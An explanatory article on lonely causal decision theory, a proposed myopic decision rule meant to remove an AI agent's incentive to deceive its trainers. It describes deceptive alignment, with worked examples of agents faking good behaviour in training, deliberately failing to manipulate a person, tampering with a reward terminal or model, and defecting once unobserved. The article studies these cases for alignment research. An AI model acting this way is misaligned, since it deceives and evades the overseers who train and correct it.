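# Lonely causal decision theory: an agent that plans as if it cannot influence other agents

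## Background: deception in training and choosing with a causal graph

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) is a rule an artificial agent could use to choose its actions. An agent that follows it plans as if its actions cannot change what other agents decide or what it will decide later. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, two AI alignment researchers, proposed the rule in August 2021 in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. They wanted an example, exact enough to compute with, of an agent that has no motive to deceive the people training it, rather than a theory of what a rational person should do.

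### Causal graphs and causal decision theory

A causal graph is a diagram of variables (nodes) joined by arrows (links) that run from causes to effects. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. We can draw this case as a graph in which "interested in the subject" has arrows to "studies" and "passes", and "studies" has an arrow to "passes". To add some invented numbers, suppose half of all students are interested, and 80% of the interested students study, compared with 20% of the others. An interested student passes with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.7 without studying, while an uninterested student passes with probability 0.6 after studying and 0.4 without. Studying therefore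 adds 0.2 to any student's chance of passing.

Simply comparing students who study with those who don't shows a much larger gap. Four in five of the students who study are interested, so 84% of them pass, compared with 46% of those who don't study. Of this 0.38 gap, 0.2 is the effect of studying and 0.18 comes from interest. To isolate the effect of studying, we intervene on the graph by setting "studies" to a chosen value, ignoring its usual causes, and leaving every other rule unchanged. Setting it to "yes" is usually written do(studies = yes). Half of the students are still interested after the intervention, so the chance of passing is 0.75 under do(studies = yes) and 0.55 under do(studies = no), a gap of 0.2.

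Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to treat its own decision as an intervention of this kind. If D is the agent's decision node, a an action open to it, x a possible outcome and U(x) the utility of that outcome, the agent should choose the a that maximizes

E[U | do(D = a)] = Σₓ P(x | do(D = a)) · U(x).

Suppose passing gives the student 10 units of utility and studying takes away 3. Studying then has an expected utility of 7.5 − 3 = 4.5, against 5.5 for not studying, so CDT recommends not studying. With ordinary conditional probabilities in place of the do() terms, the figures would be 5.4 and 4.6, and studying would have the higher expected utility. But part of that 5.4 is there only because studying is evidence that the student is the sort who tends to pass, which studying does not cause. Philosophers mostly state CDT without graphs. They have several versions of it, which agree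 wherever their background assumptions hold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The formula treats effects that pass through people the same way as effects that pass through objects. If the student's choice affects a teacher's decision, that decision is another downstream node, and a CDT agent counts whatever it can gain by influencing it. For an AI system in training, the decisions of the people who evaluate it are also downstream nodes.

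### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes deceptive alignment, the failure that LCDT is meant to prevent. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it scores well on some objective. The resulting model may itself search for actions that serve a goal, and that goal may differ from the training objective. If the model can work out that a low score will lead the training process to alter it, and its goal covers what happens after the alteration, then it has a reason to score well for the time being. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it will be deployed and can then pursue its different goal.

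Their toy case is a robot on a 3 × 3 grid that runs for five episodes, two in training and three in deployment. Training favours reaching corner A. The robot's goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible, and it knows how the setup works. If it heads for B in training, the training process rewrites its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can reach B in all three deployment episodes, so it chooses to wait. This is ordinary CDT reasoning because the robot's current move affects what the training process does, which affects the robot's own later moves, and its utility comes from those moves.

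The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's goal must extend across parameter updates, the model must have some grasp of the objective that training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. A model that fails the first condition has no reason to wait, so it pursues its own goal during training, when its developers can notice and correct it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish showing that the conditions are possible from showing that they are likely. The grid robot example addresses only whether they are possible, because it assumes that the robot has a misaligned goal and full knowledge of its situation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still lists deceptive alignment among the risks of initial training, describing it as an AI faking the desired behaviour to avoid further changes to its goals.

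### HCH and imitative amplification

The work on LCDT began with the problem of imitating a particular kind of system that Shimi and Hubinger saw as the safe alternative.

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It is an idealized process, which nobody could run, in which a human answers a question with the help of simulated copies of that human. Each copy can consult further copies in the same way, without end, which creates an enormous tree of people passing questions down and answers up.

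In imitative amplification, described by Hubinger (2020) in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, a model M is trained to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. As M improves, it helps the human give better answers, which M is then trained to imitate. Given unlimited data, model size and training time, repeating this cycle would converge to HCH.

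A model could do well at this imitation and still be deceptively aligned. Hubinger expected deception to be hard to detect directly, because a model that has become deceptive might start to obscure its reasoning. He proposed looking instead for a property that rules out deception and is easier to verify, and suggested myopia. A myopic model, in this usage, picks its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, while a non-myopic model picks its output for the consequences.

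### Why a broader class than deception

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives two reasons for not targeting deception directly. First, nobody has a good definition of it. A definition tight enough to catch every trick would need a detailed account of what people want from the system, and producing that account is close to solving the whole alignment problem. Second, even with a definition, cheating is often easier than detecting it. An AI that paints can easily plagiarize an obscure picture, while its overseers may have to search through everything anyone has painted to find out. Shimi and Hubinger expected that people overseeing a system more capable than themselves would end up banning bad behaviours one at a time, until the remaining ones were too complicated for anyone to think of.

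So they chose to "overapproximate" deception, meaning to find a broader property that excludes all deception and some other behaviour too. The broader property can be much simpler to state, but some of the behaviour it excludes is harmless. Much of the disagreement about LCDT is over how serious that loss is.

Myopia was the obvious candidate. Shimi and Hubinger traced their interest in it to *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, which Hubinger had posted under the username evhub (2019). Informally, a myopic system does the best thing available now instead of biding its time, which seems to rule out the waiting robot on the grid. This idea was hard to make precise. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had proposed several definitions, but Shimi and Hubinger judged none of them strong enough to prevent deception. They also rejected two simpler ideas.

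The first was to discount the future completely. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so setting γ = 0 should leave a learner that cares only about its present reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether it does. Their learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1:

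| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

A learner with γ = 0 ought to defect every time, and a simple policy-gradient learner did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst performers with copies of the best. The individual learners still had γ = 0, but with large populations they often came to cooperate, giving up reward now for reward later.

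A more surprising result came from Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, run with γ = 0 and no outer loop to select on results over many steps. In three of five runs, the learner settled into cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. It credited its current action with reward that was due to its previous action, the same kind of error that misled the observer of the exam results. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect. But a learner that seldom changes its behaviour has usually cooperated just before it cooperates and defected just before it defects, so its estimates lean towards the values on the table's diagonal, 0 for cooperating and −½ for defecting.

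These experiments are very small, and cooperating with one's future self is not deception. Krueger and colleagues were mainly worried about recommender systems that change their users to make them easier to predict. The lesson that applies to deception is that γ = 0 describes the training setup and does not determine what the trained system will do. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Hubinger, also distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and its main concern is cognition.

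The second idea was to let the agent plan only up to a fixed time horizon. Shimi and Hubinger objected that nobody knows how to set it. If the horizon is too short, the system is too weak to compete with less restricted ones, and if it is too long, the system has time to deceive. There may not be a safe and useful value in between, because the time needed for a deceptive plan and the time needed for honest work both depend on the situation.

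Even the strictest limit can fail. *Open Problems with Myopia* imagines a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it, and pressing is the wanted behaviour here, because holding back has the same shape as deception. Xu and Hubinger found at least two ways for the agent to talk itself out of it:

- The agent may reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If it refrains, its predecessor very probably refrained too, which spares it the −10 at a cost of only 1. (Cooperation on the ground that similar reasoners choose alike goes by the name of superrationality.)
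- The agent may not know when it is. Change the example so that the −10 falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that gives itself more than a 10% chance of already being past that step expects to lose by pressing, even though it cares about nothing except its present reward.

A CDT agent is immune to the first argument because, under do(D = a), its choice cannot alter what its predecessor did, however alike the two are. Xu and Hubinger were less sure about the second, writing only that CDT agents might avoid it. This still made CDT a reasonable starting point, which Shimi and Hubinger adopted. They dropped Newcomb's problem, the puzzle about a reliable predictor for which CDT is best known, as a test because it left the trade-off between capability and deception unclear. CDT does not prevent straightforwardly causal deception, like the grid robot's, so they added the step that gives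 LCDT its name, removing the agent's influence on other agents' decisions from the model it uses to choose.

### Whether "myopia" is the right word

LCDT therefore distinguishes effects by their causal path, regardless of how far in the future they are. An LCDT agent may care a great deal about something a century away, and plan for it, as long as its influence gets there without passing through anyone's decision. In the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, one reader found it odd to call this myopia, since the agent still plans for future impact. A defender of the term granted the point and suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead. The reader thought these were better but still basically misleading, and advised starting over.

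Another commenter, discussing what "myopia" means for imitation, said that a model predicting HCH's answers has to think about long-term consequences, because the humans in HCH would. The reply was that the imitator considers those consequences only to predict accurately, and does not choose its output to bring them about. That fits Hubinger's 2020 definition, which defines myopia by the standard a model uses to choose its output, not by what it reasons about.

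The first complaint is harder to answer, because in ordinary English a myopic planner is short-sighted, and LCDT agents need not be. Demski's description of myopia in *Partial Agency* suits them better. It treats myopia as "partial agency", in contrast to the "full agency" of a system with foresight. In this sense, an agent is myopic if it ignores some class of later effects when it chooses, and an LCDT agent ignores the effects that pass through agents.

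## How the links are cut and the choice is computed

An LCDT agent goes through five steps each time it makes a choice:

1. It takes its full model, an accurate causal graph in which labels mark the agent nodes. These are the decisions of people, of other AI systems and of the agent itself at later times.
2. It finds every path of arrows that leads from its present decision to another agent node.
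3. It removes the last link of each of these paths.
4. It gives each node that lost a link a new probability rule, by averaging the old rule over a fixed prior. The fixed prior is a set of probabilities that the agent assigns in advance to its own possible actions.
5. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility in the edited model, as a CDT agent would.

The agent uses the edited model only to choose actions. According to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, the agent can keep the full model and continue improving it, including the part that predicts how people respond to its actions.

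CDT's intervention, do(D = a), already cuts the links into the agent's decision D. LCDT keeps this step and also cuts links further downstream, where the agent's influence would enter somebody's decision.

Cutting the last link of a path, rather than the first, preserves the agent's effects on objects. Suppose a robot can call out to someone across a room, and the sound would also switch on a voice-controlled lamp. The path to the person runs from the robot's decision to the sound to the person's decision. Cutting the first link would remove the sound from the model, along with its effect on the lamp. If the last link is cut instead, the robot can still plan to switch on the lamp by calling out, but it expects the person to behave the same way whether it calls or not.

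### The rule as a formula

Let H be an agent node downstream of D. Some of H's direct causes, K, may be things that the agent's action cannot affect, such as the weather. LCDT keeps the links from K to H. Any other link into H comes from D or from something downstream of D, so it is the last link of a path from D to H, and LCDT removes it.

Write P for probabilities in the full model, P* for probabilities in the edited model, and π(b) for the prior probability of action b. The new rule for H is

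P*(h | k) = Σ_b π(b) · P(h | k, do(D = b)).

All nodes that lost no link keep their old rules. The agent then chooses the action a that maximizes

E*[U | do(D = a)] = Σₓ P*(x | do(D = a)) · U(x).

The agent evaluates a particular action a, while H responds to an average over every action b. This average is the same whichever a the agent considers. If the agent has observed something before acting, it can also condition on that observation, as in the formula for CDT in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023).

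### An example with a door

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot wants a door open, which would give it 10 units of utility. A person nearby opens the door with probability 0.9 if the robot asks and 0.1 if it doesn't. Asking lowers the robot's utility by 1. The robot can also force the door, which lowers its utility by 2 and works with probability 0.6, independently of what the person does. The fixed prior probability of asking is 0.5.

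In the full model, asking scores 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. If the robot uses force, the door stays shut only when force fails and the person doesn't open it, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Forcing scores 0.64 × 10 − 2 = 4.4, so a CDT robot asks.

An LCDT robot removes the link from its decision to the person's decision. In its model, the person then opens the door with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whatever the robot does. Asking scores 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. With force, the door stays shut with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so forcing scores 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and the robot forces the door.

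| | Person opens, full model | CDT score | Person opens, edited model | LCDT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.9 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Force | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 6 |

Judged by the full model, the robot does 3.6 worse here under LCDT. It undervalues asking, as expected, but it also overvalues forcing, because it expects that a person it hasn't asked will open the door half the time.

If we add the option of doing nothing, it scores 1 in the full model and 5 in the edited one. An LCDT robot would never ask, because in its edited model asking has the same effect as doing nothing but scores 1 point lower.

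Although the door is downstream of the person's decision, the robot still plans to affect it, because force reaches the door along a path with no agent in it. Hubinger made the general point in the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, where a reader had assumed that an LCDT agent could not plan to affect anything downstream of another agent.

### When the prior affects the choice

Shimi and Hubinger did not know how an agent should compute the fixed prior, but they found that it made no difference to the choice in any of their test problems. It can only matter if two conditions both hold:

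- The agent can influence some later node along a path with no agent in it.
- Another agent, itself downstream of the first agent's decision, also influences that node.

The door meets both conditions, and the prior matters there. If the prior probability of asking is q, the person opens the door with probability 0.1 + 0.8q in the edited model. At q = 0.9 this is 0.82, so forcing scores 7.28 and waiting scores 8.2. The robot therefore waits without asking, although a person who hasn't been asked opens the door only 10% of the time. The robot switches from forcing to waiting when q rises above about 0.71.

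The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Whether the agent asks or waits, only the person determines whether the door opens, so changing the prior changes both scores by the same amount, and waiting still scores exactly 1 more than asking. The prior does affect the comparison with forcing, because forcing the door is worth less when the person is likely to open it anyway.

### Where the prior might come from

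Two posts from 2016 had already worked on nearly the same problem, and they show what is at stake in the choice of prior. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Jessica Taylor formalized an idea of Chris Olah's for an AI that pursues a goal while ignoring its influence through one chosen variable, such as whether someone presses its shutdown button. The formula uses two probability distributions over actions. One of them, d, determines how the ignored variable behaves, and the other, d′, is the one the AI optimizes:

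1. Draw an action A from d and let it determine the ignored variable B.
2. Draw a separate action A′ from d′.
3. Let A′ and that value of B together determine the outcome, and score the outcome.

Taylor then requires the two to agree. A distribution d counts as optimal only if no other distribution d′ does better given the values of B that d produces. In LCDT's terms, the prior has to match what the agent does. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists, as long as the agent may randomize.

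For the robot with three options, a prior of 0.5 on asking fails this test because the robot never asks. The only prior that passes puts all its weight on forcing. Under that prior, the person opens the door with probability 0.1, and forcing scores 4.4, waiting 1 and asking 0, so the robot forces the door. Its estimate of 4.4 is correct, unlike its earlier estimate of 6. The better prior improves the robot's forecast but doesn't make it better at getting help, because it still doesn't ask.

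Agreement doesn't always produce accurate forecasts. One reader of Taylor's post suggested a game in which the AI outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the AI wins only if the two outputs differ. The AI always loses this game, but the distribution that passes Taylor's test is a coin flip, and an AI that evaluates its options this way expects to win half the time.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016) dropped the requirement of agreement. It proposed cutting the ignored variable off from the action and filling it in with a separate distribution that the AI does not optimize, which is almost exactly LCDT's refilling step. A commenter pointed out that if the filler distribution is random behaviour, and people would have no reason to shut down an AI that behaved randomly, the AI will be confident that nobody will press its shutdown button. It will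 then make no effort to check whether anyone has, however alarming its real behaviour is. Another suggestion in the comments was to take all the AI's past actions into account and average only over the present one.

Years later, a reader found a more serious flaw in the note's formula. The formula fixes the probability that someone presses the button, but it predicts the outcome by conditioning on whether they did. An AI could enter a lottery and arrange for someone to press the button if it loses. An unpressed button would then mean the ticket had won, so the formula would assign the win whatever probability it had fixed for "unpressed". LCDT avoids this because it removes the link from the lottery to the person's decision, so in the edited model the state of the button carries no information about the ticket. Taylor's formula also avoids it, by setting the button's state with an intervention.

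### Holtman's translation

Koen Holtman, who had been designing AI systems along similar lines, restated LCDT more exactly in the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. He used causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark some nodes as decisions and others as utilities. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what an AI system has reason to influence. Adding a function for each non-decision node and probabilities for all outside sources of chance turns a diagram into a model one can compute with.

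*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) separates the "learning world", in which the agent acts and gathers data, from the "planning world", a model the agent builds to choose its actions. The agent computes the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the real one. Designers usually want the planning world to be as accurate as possible, but in counterfactual planning they deliberately make it inaccurate to remove an unwanted incentive.

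One of Holtman's agents has a terminal through which people can correct its reward function. Its initial reward function gives a reward of 1 for each paperclip. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal to install a new reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. An agent with an accurate planning world installs the new function. Holtman redraws the arrows in the planning world so that the present reward function determines the reward at every later step. The agent then gains nothing by tampering with the terminal, so it makes paperclips.

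In this scheme, LCDT's edited model is a planning world that predicts other agents less accurately than the agent's information would allow. LCDT also needs a diagram with arrows into decisions, since otherwise there is nothing to cut. Many diagrams of decision problems omit these arrows, but causal influence diagrams include them to represent what the decision-maker knows.

Holtman's comment went on to list several things that the definition leaves open. It does not say where the full model comes from. In the test problems the authors drew it by hand, but an agent could also learn it from data, or learn parts of it and have the rest built in. This affects what the agent is able to cut. A learned model might use a single node for the state of a whole room, people and furniture included, and someone would have to split that node before LCDT could treat the people differently from the furniture.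 (Mistakes in labelling agents are a separate problem, which comes up later.)

The definition also leaves open whether the prior may depend on what happened before the decision. Suppose the robot's loudspeaker broke yesterday. If the prior takes this into account, it gives asking a probability of 0, and the robot correctly expects the person to open the door one time in ten. If the prior stays at 0.5, the robot expects help half the time. Holtman saw this freedom as a potentially useful setting that designers could adjust to trade the suppression of manipulation against practical effectiveness. However, it makes the diagram more complex. With ten later decisions to refill, the diagram needs ten extra sub-diagrams to represent what each decision-maker would have observed.

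### Cutting links into or out of agent nodes

Holtman also suggested that it may be simpler to keep the links into an agent node and cut the links out of it. In the door example, the person in the model would respond to requests as usual, but the door would depend on a stand-in instead of the person. The stand-in is a new node that opens the door with probability 0.5, so the scores are still 4 for asking and 6 for forcing. It could make better predictions by using earlier events as inputs, as long as none of those events are effects of the robot's present action. If they were, the influence that LCDT removes would come back through the stand-in.

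The two versions do differ by Holtman's definition of indifference. An agent is indifferent to a node if replacing that node's rule with any other leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged. The robot is indifferent to the person's decision when the outgoing links are cut, but not when the incoming links are cut, as in LCDT's own definition. In that case, a more helpful person would still raise the robot's expected utility, but the robot has no way to make the person more helpful.

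### Refilling several nodes

The method is also ambiguous when the agent cuts more than one node, because it can average the nodes separately or jointly. Suppose a door takes two people to open, and both pull if the robot asks them and neither pulls otherwise. The prior on asking is again 0.5. If the robot averages the nodes separately, each person pulls with probability 0.5, independently of the other. The door opens with probability 0.25, and half the time one person pulls alone, which never happens in the full model. If the robot averages the nodes jointly, it imagines one action drawn from the prior and lets both people respond to it. The door then opens with probability 0.5, and nobody pulls alone.

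The formula given earlier refills one node at a time. The joint version replaces it with a single distribution over everyone's decisions:

P*(h₁, h₂) = Σ_b π(b) · P(h₁, h₂ | do(D = b)).

The choice between joint and separate refilling matters more if we take the definition literally. Suppose the robot asks one person for help, and that person calls a second person over. The path from the robot to the second person ends in the link between the two people, so a literal reading removes that link as well. With separate refilling, the second person's behaviour would then not depend on the first one's call. Shimi and Hubinger are unlikely to have wanted this, since they rejected a variant of LCDT for being unable to model other agents interacting. Joint refilling keeps the two people's behaviour consistent. So does a looser reading that removes only the link from the robot to the first person,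 which is enough to cut the robot off from both. Joint refilling is built into the method in Taylor's post. In one example, the ignored variable is a string of ten bits recording whether someone has pressed the shutdown button at each of ten steps, and the AI draws the whole string at once.

### Removing the incentive to control

Holtman comments that the cut removes what Everitt and colleagues had already defined as an "instrumental control incentive". An agent has such an incentive over a variable X if controlling X is a means to higher utility. To test for one, we assume that the agent takes its best action but that X alone behaves as though the agent had done something else. If this can change the expected utility, the incentive exists.

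In the full model of the first door example, asking is the best action and scores 8. If the robot lost the 1 point for asking but the person behaved as though nobody had asked, the score would be 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive over the person's decision. In the edited model, the same change would not affect the score, because the person opens the door with probability 0.5 whether or not the robot asks.

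Everitt and colleagues also prove that this kind of incentive over X is possible only if the graph has a path of arrows from the agent's decision through X to its utility. If there is such a path, some choice of probabilities and utilities for that graph produces the incentive. LCDT removes every such path through an agent node, so an LCDT agent has no incentive of this kind over those nodes. The proof covers a single decision, with any later decisions already filled in, and assumes that the graph is right.

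Everitt and colleagues remove an incentive by changing the agent's objective. For example, a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks has an incentive to shift its users' opinions, since some opinions make clicks easier to win. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the users' original opinions. This removes the path from posts through changed opinions to reward. LCDT instead changes the model the agent plans with and keeps the objective the same.

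Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method closer to LCDT. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The agent is then trained only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. To fill in that part, they work out how it would develop under a default action or a trusted default policy. Where that is too hard, they use a rule of thumb for how it usually changes, or hold it at its present value. This default serves the same purpose as LCDT's prior, and it fills in the whole course of the delicate state jointly. Whatever the method, the filled-in values must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's present action.

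The part of the environment marked as delicate can be something other than a decision, such as a person's position. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. The agent gets 1 for going the long way round and 10 for taking the short path, which it can clear by pushing the person into the river. A standard agent pushes the person in, while an agent trained with the person's position marked as delicate goes the long way, though it will take the short path if the person has fallen in for some other reason. LCDT would not protect the person here unless the model treated standing on the path as a decision, because the push moves the person without acting through anyone's decision.

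Farquhar and colleagues state that removing an incentive does not remove the influence. The result is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They tested this in a simulation of content recommendation in which people grow more interested in whatever they see. Training the recommenders without an incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences, with little loss of accuracy. It did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

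## What the rule does on the original test problems

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger worked out what CDT and LCDT choose in ten small decision problems. They used eight to check whether an agent can still do useful work and avoid changing its own workings. In the other two, deception gives the agent the highest utility. The utilities represent the agent's own goal, not rewards from a training process, so the problems don't cover how the agent might have acquired that goal.

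| Problem | Wanted choice | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The person's likelier action | As wanted | As wanted |
| Argmax HCH | HCH's likelier action | As wanted | As wanted |
| Approval by formula | The approved action | As wanted | As wanted |
| Approval by a person | The approved action | As wanted | Indifferent |
| Imitation with self-modification | No self-modification | As wanted | Indifferent |
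| Approval with self-modification (two versions) | No self-modification | As wanted | Indifferent |
| Argmax HCH with self-modification | No self-modification | Alters its model of HCH | Indifferent |
| Iterated imitation | Imitate in every round | Fails on purpose until the last round | As wanted |
| (N,M)-deception | Always defect | Sometimes cooperates | As wanted |

"Indifferent" means that all the options have the same expected utility in the edited model, so the rule doesn't pick one.

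### Imitation and approval

In the imitation problem, a person chooses action a with probability 1/4 and action b with probability 3/4. The agent knows these probabilities but not the choice, and it gets 1 unit of utility if it picks the same action. Its expected utility is 0.25 for a and 0.75 for b, so it should pick b every time. If it copied the person's probabilities instead, it would match only 62.5% of the time. The person doesn't respond to the agent, so LCDT has no link to cut and chooses b, as CDT does.

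Argmax HCH is the same problem with HCH in place of the person. The simulated people in HCH influence one another, but the agent's output influences none of them. LCDT therefore keeps all the links between them, so the agent can predict HCH's answer as well as a CDT agent can.

In the approval problems, the agent picks one of two actions, and only one earns approval, which is worth 1. In one version, a formula compares the agent's action with the wanted one. No agent node is on the path from the action to the approval, so both rules choose the wanted action.

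In the other version, a person looks at the action and decides whether to approve it. A CDT agent still chooses the wanted action, which scores 1, while the other action scores 0. LCDT cuts the link from the agent's action to the person's decision. If the fixed prior gives the wanted action a probability of 0.7, the person in the edited model approves with probability 0.7 whatever the agent does, so both actions score 0.7. The two actions tie under any other prior too, so the agent may know which answer the person wants and still have no reason to give it. Shimi and Hubinger counted this as a loss of capability, and the same loss occurs in any task where an AI is useful only through someone's response.

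### Problems with self-modification

In the self-modification versions, the agent can first choose the algorithm that will make its later decision. In the imitation problem, a CDT agent that doesn't modify itself will pick b and score 0.75. No other algorithm scores higher, and one that always picks a scores only 0.25, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

LCDT cuts the link from the earlier decision to the later one. Suppose the refilled later decision picks b with probability 0.9. The agent then expects to match with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, whichever algorithm it installs, so it doesn't object to installing the one that always picks a. Shimi and Hubinger were content with this because they assumed that an indifferent agent would do nothing, since that takes the least effort. But even a tiny benefit from the change along some path with no agent in it would break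 the tie.

The approval problems work the same way. A CDT agent has nothing to gain from modifying itself, and an LCDT agent expects self-modification to have no effect. In the later decision, an LCDT agent that has not modified itself chooses the wanted action if a formula awards the approval, but is indifferent if a person does.

CDT fails in argmax HCH with self-modification, where the agent can also alter the simulated people in its own model of HCH and its utility depends on agreeing with that model. Suppose the model answers a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4. The agent scores 0.75 if it leaves the model alone and 1 if it alters the model to always answer b, so a CDT agent tampers with the model it is supposed to imitate. Shimi and Hubinger considered such tampering especially important to prevent in an AI that people rely on for its simulations.

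Under LCDT, the agent has no reason to tamper with the simulated people. Its model labels them as agent nodes, so it expects them to answer the same way whether it alters them or not. This result depends on the labels, because an LCDT agent would choose as a CDT agent does if the model represented HCH as ordinary machinery.

Holtman, commenting on the post, found it hard to see how to extend these diagrams to an agent that makes several decisions over time. Representing self-modification in that setting usually takes many extra nodes.

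### Iterated imitation

The iterated imitation problem has n rounds. In each of the first n − 1 rounds, the agent knows what the person will do and gets 1 for doing the same. In the last round, a match is worth 2n. The person normally chooses at random in that round, but if the agent has failed to match the person in every earlier round, the person copies the agent's last action, so a match is certain.

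With five rounds, an agent that always imitates gets 4 from the first four rounds and has an even chance of getting 10 in the last, for an expected total of 9. An agent that deliberately fails the first four rounds gets 10. With n rounds, the expected total is (n − 1) + n = 2n − 1 for always imitating and 2n for deliberately failing all but the last round.

A CDT agent fails on purpose and has no reason to abandon the plan partway through. After failing the first round, it expects 10 from continuing to fail and 8 from imitating for the rest of the game. The expected value of imitating drops to 7 after two failures and 6 after three, while that of continuing to fail stays at 10. Evidential decision theory, which uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead of do() terms, also recommends failing.

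The margin at the start is only 1 because the last round's prize, 2n, is close to the threshold above which deliberate failure is better. If the last round were worth K, honest imitation would earn (n − 1) + K/2 and deliberate failure would earn K, so failure would earn more whenever K exceeded 2(n − 1). For five rounds, that threshold is 8.

The problem has the structure of deceptive alignment because the agent behaves differently now to change what a person does later, although a deceptively aligned model does well early on and this agent does badly. In each early round, LCDT cuts the links from the agent's choice to its later choices and to the person's last one. The agent then expects the same from the later rounds whatever it does now, so imitating is worth exactly 1 more than failing. This would hold even if the last round were worth a million. In the last round, the person chooses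 at random and the agent is indifferent between its actions. Its expected total is 9, which is 1 less than CDT's.

### The (N,M)-deception problem

This problem models training followed by deployment more directly. The agent passes through up to N training nodes, where an overseer sees its action, and then up to M deployment nodes, where there is no overseer. It can cooperate or defect at each node, but it can't tell which node it is at or remember the earlier ones.

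- Defecting in training gives 1 and ends the run.
- Defecting in deployment gives 4 and ends the run.
- Cooperating gives nothing and moves the agent to the next node. If it cooperates at the last node, the run ends with 0.

An agent that knew where it was would cooperate throughout training and then defect. This agent has to use the same probability of defecting, q, at every node. With one training node and one deployment node, the expected utility of a policy fixed in advance is

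q · 1 + (1 − q) · q · 4 = 5q − 4q².

This is highest at q = 5/8, where it equals 25/16, or about 1.56. Always defecting earns 1.

Shimi and Hubinger wrote that most analyses of this version put the probability of defecting at 1/3. That figure comes from the puzzle they adapted, the absent-minded driver, which has different payoffs. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) described a driver who needs to take the second exit from a highway but can't tell the two exits apart. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, and 1 for missing both. The best advance policy is to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection, which has an expected payoff of 4/3. In the deception problem, the payoff for leaving at the first exit is 1 instead of 0, and the payoff for never leaving is 0 instead of 1, so the best policy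 exits with a higher probability.

A CDT agent chooses when it reaches a node rather than fixing a policy in advance, and Piccione and Rubinstein found that the two approaches can conflict. If the driver can't randomize, the best plan is to continue at both intersections, for a payoff of 1. But a driver who is following this plan and reaches an intersection should think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then has an expected payoff of 2, so the driver wants to abandon the plan without having learned anything unexpected. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that planning and acting do involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox.

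Yudkowsky, in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, compares the two methods for a driver who can randomize. In Piccione and Rubinstein's method, the driver at an intersection considers switching to a new policy for the rest of the trip. In the method of Aumann and colleagues, the driver treats the decision at the other intersection as fixed and considers changing only the present one. Either way, we look for a policy that the driver would have no reason to change. Applying both methods to the deception problem gives the last column of this table:

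| Method | Driver exits | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy fixed in advance | 1/3 | 5/8 |
| Piccione and Rubinstein | 5/9 | 3/4 |
| Aumann and colleagues | 1/3 | 5/8 |

All of these probabilities are below 1, so the error doesn't affect Shimi and Hubinger's conclusion that a CDT agent would not always defect.

They added that the probability might approach 1 if there were far more deployment nodes than training nodes. For the best advance policy, the opposite is true. If the agent cooperates with probability c at each node, its expected utility is

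(1 − cᴺ) + 4cᴺ(1 − cᴹ),

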